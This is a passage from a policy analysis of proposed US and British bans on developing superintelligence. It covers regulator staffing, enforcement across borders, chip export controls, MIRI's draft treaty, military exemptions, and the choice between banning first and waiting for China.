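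The European Commission has said that the AI Office employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. Their work also covers research funding and help for businesses. The office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but only some of its staff could test a frontier model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. At the prices used above for the large training run, the full $10 million would buy about 320 H100s. Like the British institute, the centre relies on voluntary agreements and cannot order a company to stop.

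None of these bodies could monitor every large developer closely. METR needed about 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. At that pace, one team would need more than a year to do the same at five laboratories, and longer if any of them had something to hide.

The 2024 Senate bill gives an idea of the staff a dedicated regulator might need. Its review office could have hired 50 specialists outside the usual civil service rules and set their pay freely. At least eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent it one or more employees for a year. The office would have had up to 90 days to review each new model. If every review took the full 90 days, ten models a year would mean two or three reviews at a time, with about 20 specialists for each. Thirty models a year would leave about seven specialists for each review and none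 for surprise inspections.

Finding qualified inspectors would probably be harder than paying them. Employing fifty experts at £200,000 each would cost £10 million a year, less than renting the computing power for one training run of 10^25 operations. But most people who know how to uncover a secret training run learned it at the companies they would inspect. A rule against inspecting a recent employer would reduce the conflict of interest, but also the number of available inspectors.

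## What a national ban achieves when other countries continue

Inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, however skilled they are. That limit underlies the most common objection to a national ban, which rests on four premises:

1. A company that faces a ban can move its research abroad.
2. Rival countries, above all China, will continue whatever the first country does.
3. The country that stops will lose its influence over the technology.
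4. Superintelligence will arrive about as soon, and be at least as dangerous.

If all four premises are true, a national ban has major drawbacks and no benefit. But some are stronger than others, and the first is much truer of Britain than of the United States.

### Where the chips and researchers are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States accounted for about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers identified in the study, and China for 15%. These shares are rough, because the data end in March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Leading AI researchers were more spread out, with 42% working in the United States and 28% in China in 2022, according to the *Global AI Talent Tracker* from MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China.

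An American laboratory could move its staff abroad in a week, but its data centres would take years to replace. Many countries could power 10,000 H100 chips, but half a million would need about 700 megawatts, and few places have that much spare power. The US government could also block exports of the best chips, since American companies design them.

According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, employees who broke the law but were not decision-makers could face a ten-year ban from the industry under the US bill. This penalty might encourage people to leave the country, since a barred engineer could still take a job in Toronto or Abu Dhabi.

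Leaving Britain would be much easier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California and could move a banned project there. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of Britain's largest AI supercomputers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s and would need nearly eight weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

An American ban would stop the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A British ban would take some excellent researchers off the work and stop American laboratories from using Britain as a refuge, but it would barely slow the leading companies.

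### What China is doing

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese government plans emphasize using AI more than reaching superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal.

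China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, but the Chinese government does not appear to have proposed a ban on superintelligence. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments can therefore agree on a red line for AI, though this one required them to give up very little.

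After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel would be useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, but both countries remain free to train any AI system they choose.

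The second premise is therefore plausible but untested. Nobody knows whether China would stop in return for an American halt, because no American president has offered one.

### Whether stopping alone reduces the risk

If Chinese developers are seven months behind, an American ban would delay the first superintelligence by about that long even if China kept going at full speed. The delay could be longer, because Chinese developers learn from American papers and train on the output of American models. It could also be shorter, because without export controls the chips that American laboratories stopped buying might go to Chinese developers and speed up their work.

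The effect on risk depends on whether some builders would be safer than others. Suppose an American laboratory has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and a 10% chance of losing control of it, while a Chinese laboratory would have a 30% chance of losing control. Without a ban, the total risk is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

If the United States stopped and China did not, the risk would rise to 30%. The ban would reduce the total risk only if it had more than a 53% chance of bringing China into a lasting agreement. But if each laboratory had a 30% chance of losing control, any chance of an agreement would make the ban worthwhile.

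These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Opponents of a unilateral ban tend to assume that their own country would be more careful than others. Sobel expects every builder to lose control, so for him it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first. The calculation also leaves out the danger that opponents would see in a superintelligence under Chinese control.

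A national ban would reduce a country's influence less than critics suggest, at least in the case of the United States, which would keep its chip designers, data centres and huge market. Britain has less to bargain with, but it can bring governments together. It hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where China and the United States both signed the declaration.

### A London team with a data centre in Norway

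Suppose engineers in London set out to build a superintelligence and train it on rented chips in Norway. Clause 38 of ControlAI's May draft makes their work an offence only if they carry it out in the United Kingdom. The work counts as carried out there if "a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place in the country.

Almost all the computation happens in Norway, but the engineers in London write the code, choose the data, watch the run and restart it when it fails. A court would probably convict them, because the word "or" suggests that a substantial part of one kind of step is enough for an offence. Other arrangements would lead to different results.

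| Arrangement | Steps in Britain | Likely result under clause 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in London, chips in Norway | Technical and organisational | Offence |
| Engineers and chips in Norway, board in London | Approval and funding | Uncertain |
| Everyone and everything in Norway | None | No offence, even for British citizens |
| Engineers in California, chips in Wales | Computational | Offence, including for the Californian managers |

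The London board is the hardest case. Clause 38 lets a court consider approval and funding decisions only to decide whether someone directed work in the United Kingdom. Those decisions do not make work done in Norway count as British. A prosecutor would have to argue that the board's decisions were a substantial part of the organisational steps. The drafters could settle the question by making it an offence to direct prohibited work from Britain, wherever the work is done.

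Parliament could also extend the ban to British citizens abroad, as it did for biological weapons. British engineers who emigrated would then still be subject to the ban, though prosecutors might need another country to extradite them.

Even in the first case, evidence would be hard to gather. A Norwegian supplier arguably makes computing power available in Britain by renting it to a London customer, so ministers could add the supplier to their register. But they could do little to make it answer questions. Inspectors would have to rely on the code and messages in the London office, or ask the Norwegian authorities for help.

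The American bill would be easier to apply to people who fund work abroad than to those who do the work there. HK01 reports that the bill prohibits funding superintelligence as well as building it. An investor who sent money from New York to a laboratory in Norway would be acting at least partly inside the United States. Applying the bill to an American engineer working in Norway would be harder, because courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

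### Chip exports as enforcement

Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would work with the State Department on the agreements, according to Roll Call. But a statement of policy leaves the president wide discretion. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. A later president could make a similar decision and still claim to be pursuing an agreement.

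Sanders's data-centre moratorium, S. 4214, leaves much less discretion. Under Section 4, the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires in the United States. The hardware includes chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage. The export ban also covers re-exports through a third country and transfers within a country, so a buyer could not order chips for a weather service and then sell them to an AI laboratory in the same country.

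The main problem is the test of comparable laws. Other countries would need more than safety reviews to pass it, because the moratorium also calls for laws that cover union jobs in data centres, end subsidies and give local communities a veto. If Britain banned superintelligence but kept subsidising data centres, then on a strict reading it would lose access to American chips, just as China would. The controls would also start on the day the moratorium became law, before other countries had time to pass anything. If the aim is to spread a ban on superintelligence, access to chips should depend on having a comparable ban.

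Foreign developers would still have ways to get computing power. The section covers hardware, so they could rent American chips over the internet, and chips already abroad would stay there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gave a central estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a very wide range. If all of them were H100s, that would be enough for 14 runs of 10^25 operations at once. China also makes its own chips, though it cannot buy the most advanced machines for producing them, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A lasting restriction would therefore need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as the United States.

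### Britain's duty to seek a treaty

The British draft has no export controls, but Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement on a worldwide prohibition with inspections. The agreement should be open to countries that did not sign at first and let its members take measures to induce outsiders to join. In each half of the year, Britain would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the risks. It would also have to work with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

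Within six months, the government would also need plans in case someone abroad was close to building a superintelligence or had built one. Officials would rehearse the plans twice a year. An annual report to Parliament would cover cross-border evasion and progress in the negotiations, and the first report would set out Britain's aims for them.

A court could enforce the duty to report, but it could hardly order the Home Secretary to persuade China. The G20, the campaigners' preferred forum, would also have to change its approach. It currently relies on existing regulators, and existing international frameworks on AI are not binding, according to Forkast.

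### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The most complete draft of such a treaty is by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would limit training runs and unmonitored chips, and would track new chips from the factory onward. They would not sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members.

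The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check, such as work on more efficient training methods or ways to train one model across many scattered computers. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also visit suspicious sites, using tips from whistleblowers and from coalition members' intelligence agencies.

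A country suspected of a serious breach would normally first face trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never joined.

The right to use force is the most contentious part of the draft. If American intelligence mistook a weather-forecasting centre in Russia for a secret laboratory, a strike on it could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues consider force justified because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would probably sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence even without a treaty. If they are right, an agreement could make attacks less likely by letting governments inspect first,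 though a written right to attack could also give a government a pretext for one.

Another objection is that enforcing the research limits would require officials to monitor what scientists think about and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A country such as India or France might also refuse to join a system in which two rivals control the technology and approve each other's exceptions. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken the agreement. Waiting could therefore make it harder to enforce.

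### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

A government is unlikely to join an agreement that lets the other side's army continue the banned work, but it may want to exempt its own. The British draft has no military exemption. Clauses 11 and 16 apply the bans on superintelligence and automated AI research to the Crown, which includes the armed forces and the intelligence services.

However, Part 4 of the draft, which covers penalties and inspections, has no equivalent clause. British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it says so or clearly implies it. The Ministry of Defence could therefore argue that it must obey the ban but need not admit the inspectors. The drafters should add the missing clause and let inspectors with security clearance report to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees the spy agencies. Otherwise ministers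 would be checking their own work, because the Home Secretary would authorise the inspections and is also responsible for MI5.

The American sponsors' summary mentions no military exemption and says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but that wording may not cover the federal government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. "Entity" is broader, but a bill that expressly named federal agencies would leave less room for argument.

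A strict ban could stop armed forces from studying systems they might have to defend against. Lawmakers could allow them to test captured or foreign models in isolated facilities while forbidding them to build a superintelligence. A secret exemption for building one would undermine any treaty, because China would have to assume that the Pentagon was using the exemption.

### Ban first or wait for China

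Trump favors having no ban. Roll Call reported that he told the UN General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration sees AI as a race against China and relies on companies' promises to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. This policy makes sense only if the winner can control the AI it builds.

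Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow development by agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. His plan could begin without a new law and would let companies keep releasing useful products. But competitors who agree to slow down may breach antitrust law, and any company can leave a voluntary agreement when a rival gets ahead. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

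Others would limit AI only together with China. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is far short of a ban. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Limiting AI only together with China avoids the danger of stopping alone, but it also gives each government a reason to wait for the other and gives China a veto over American safety law.

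Sanders, Casar and Sobel would ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate. An American government that had already stopped its own companies could ask China to stop without looking as if it wanted to protect its lead. But it would have given up something it could have traded, and China might keep working anyway. Congress could reduce that risk by starting the two parts of the Sanders bill at different times. The permanent ban could start at once, since it would sacrifice little while nobody can build a superintelligence. The wider pause on advanced AI, which would make American companies lose their lead, could start once China accepted a similar pause and inspectors could check it.
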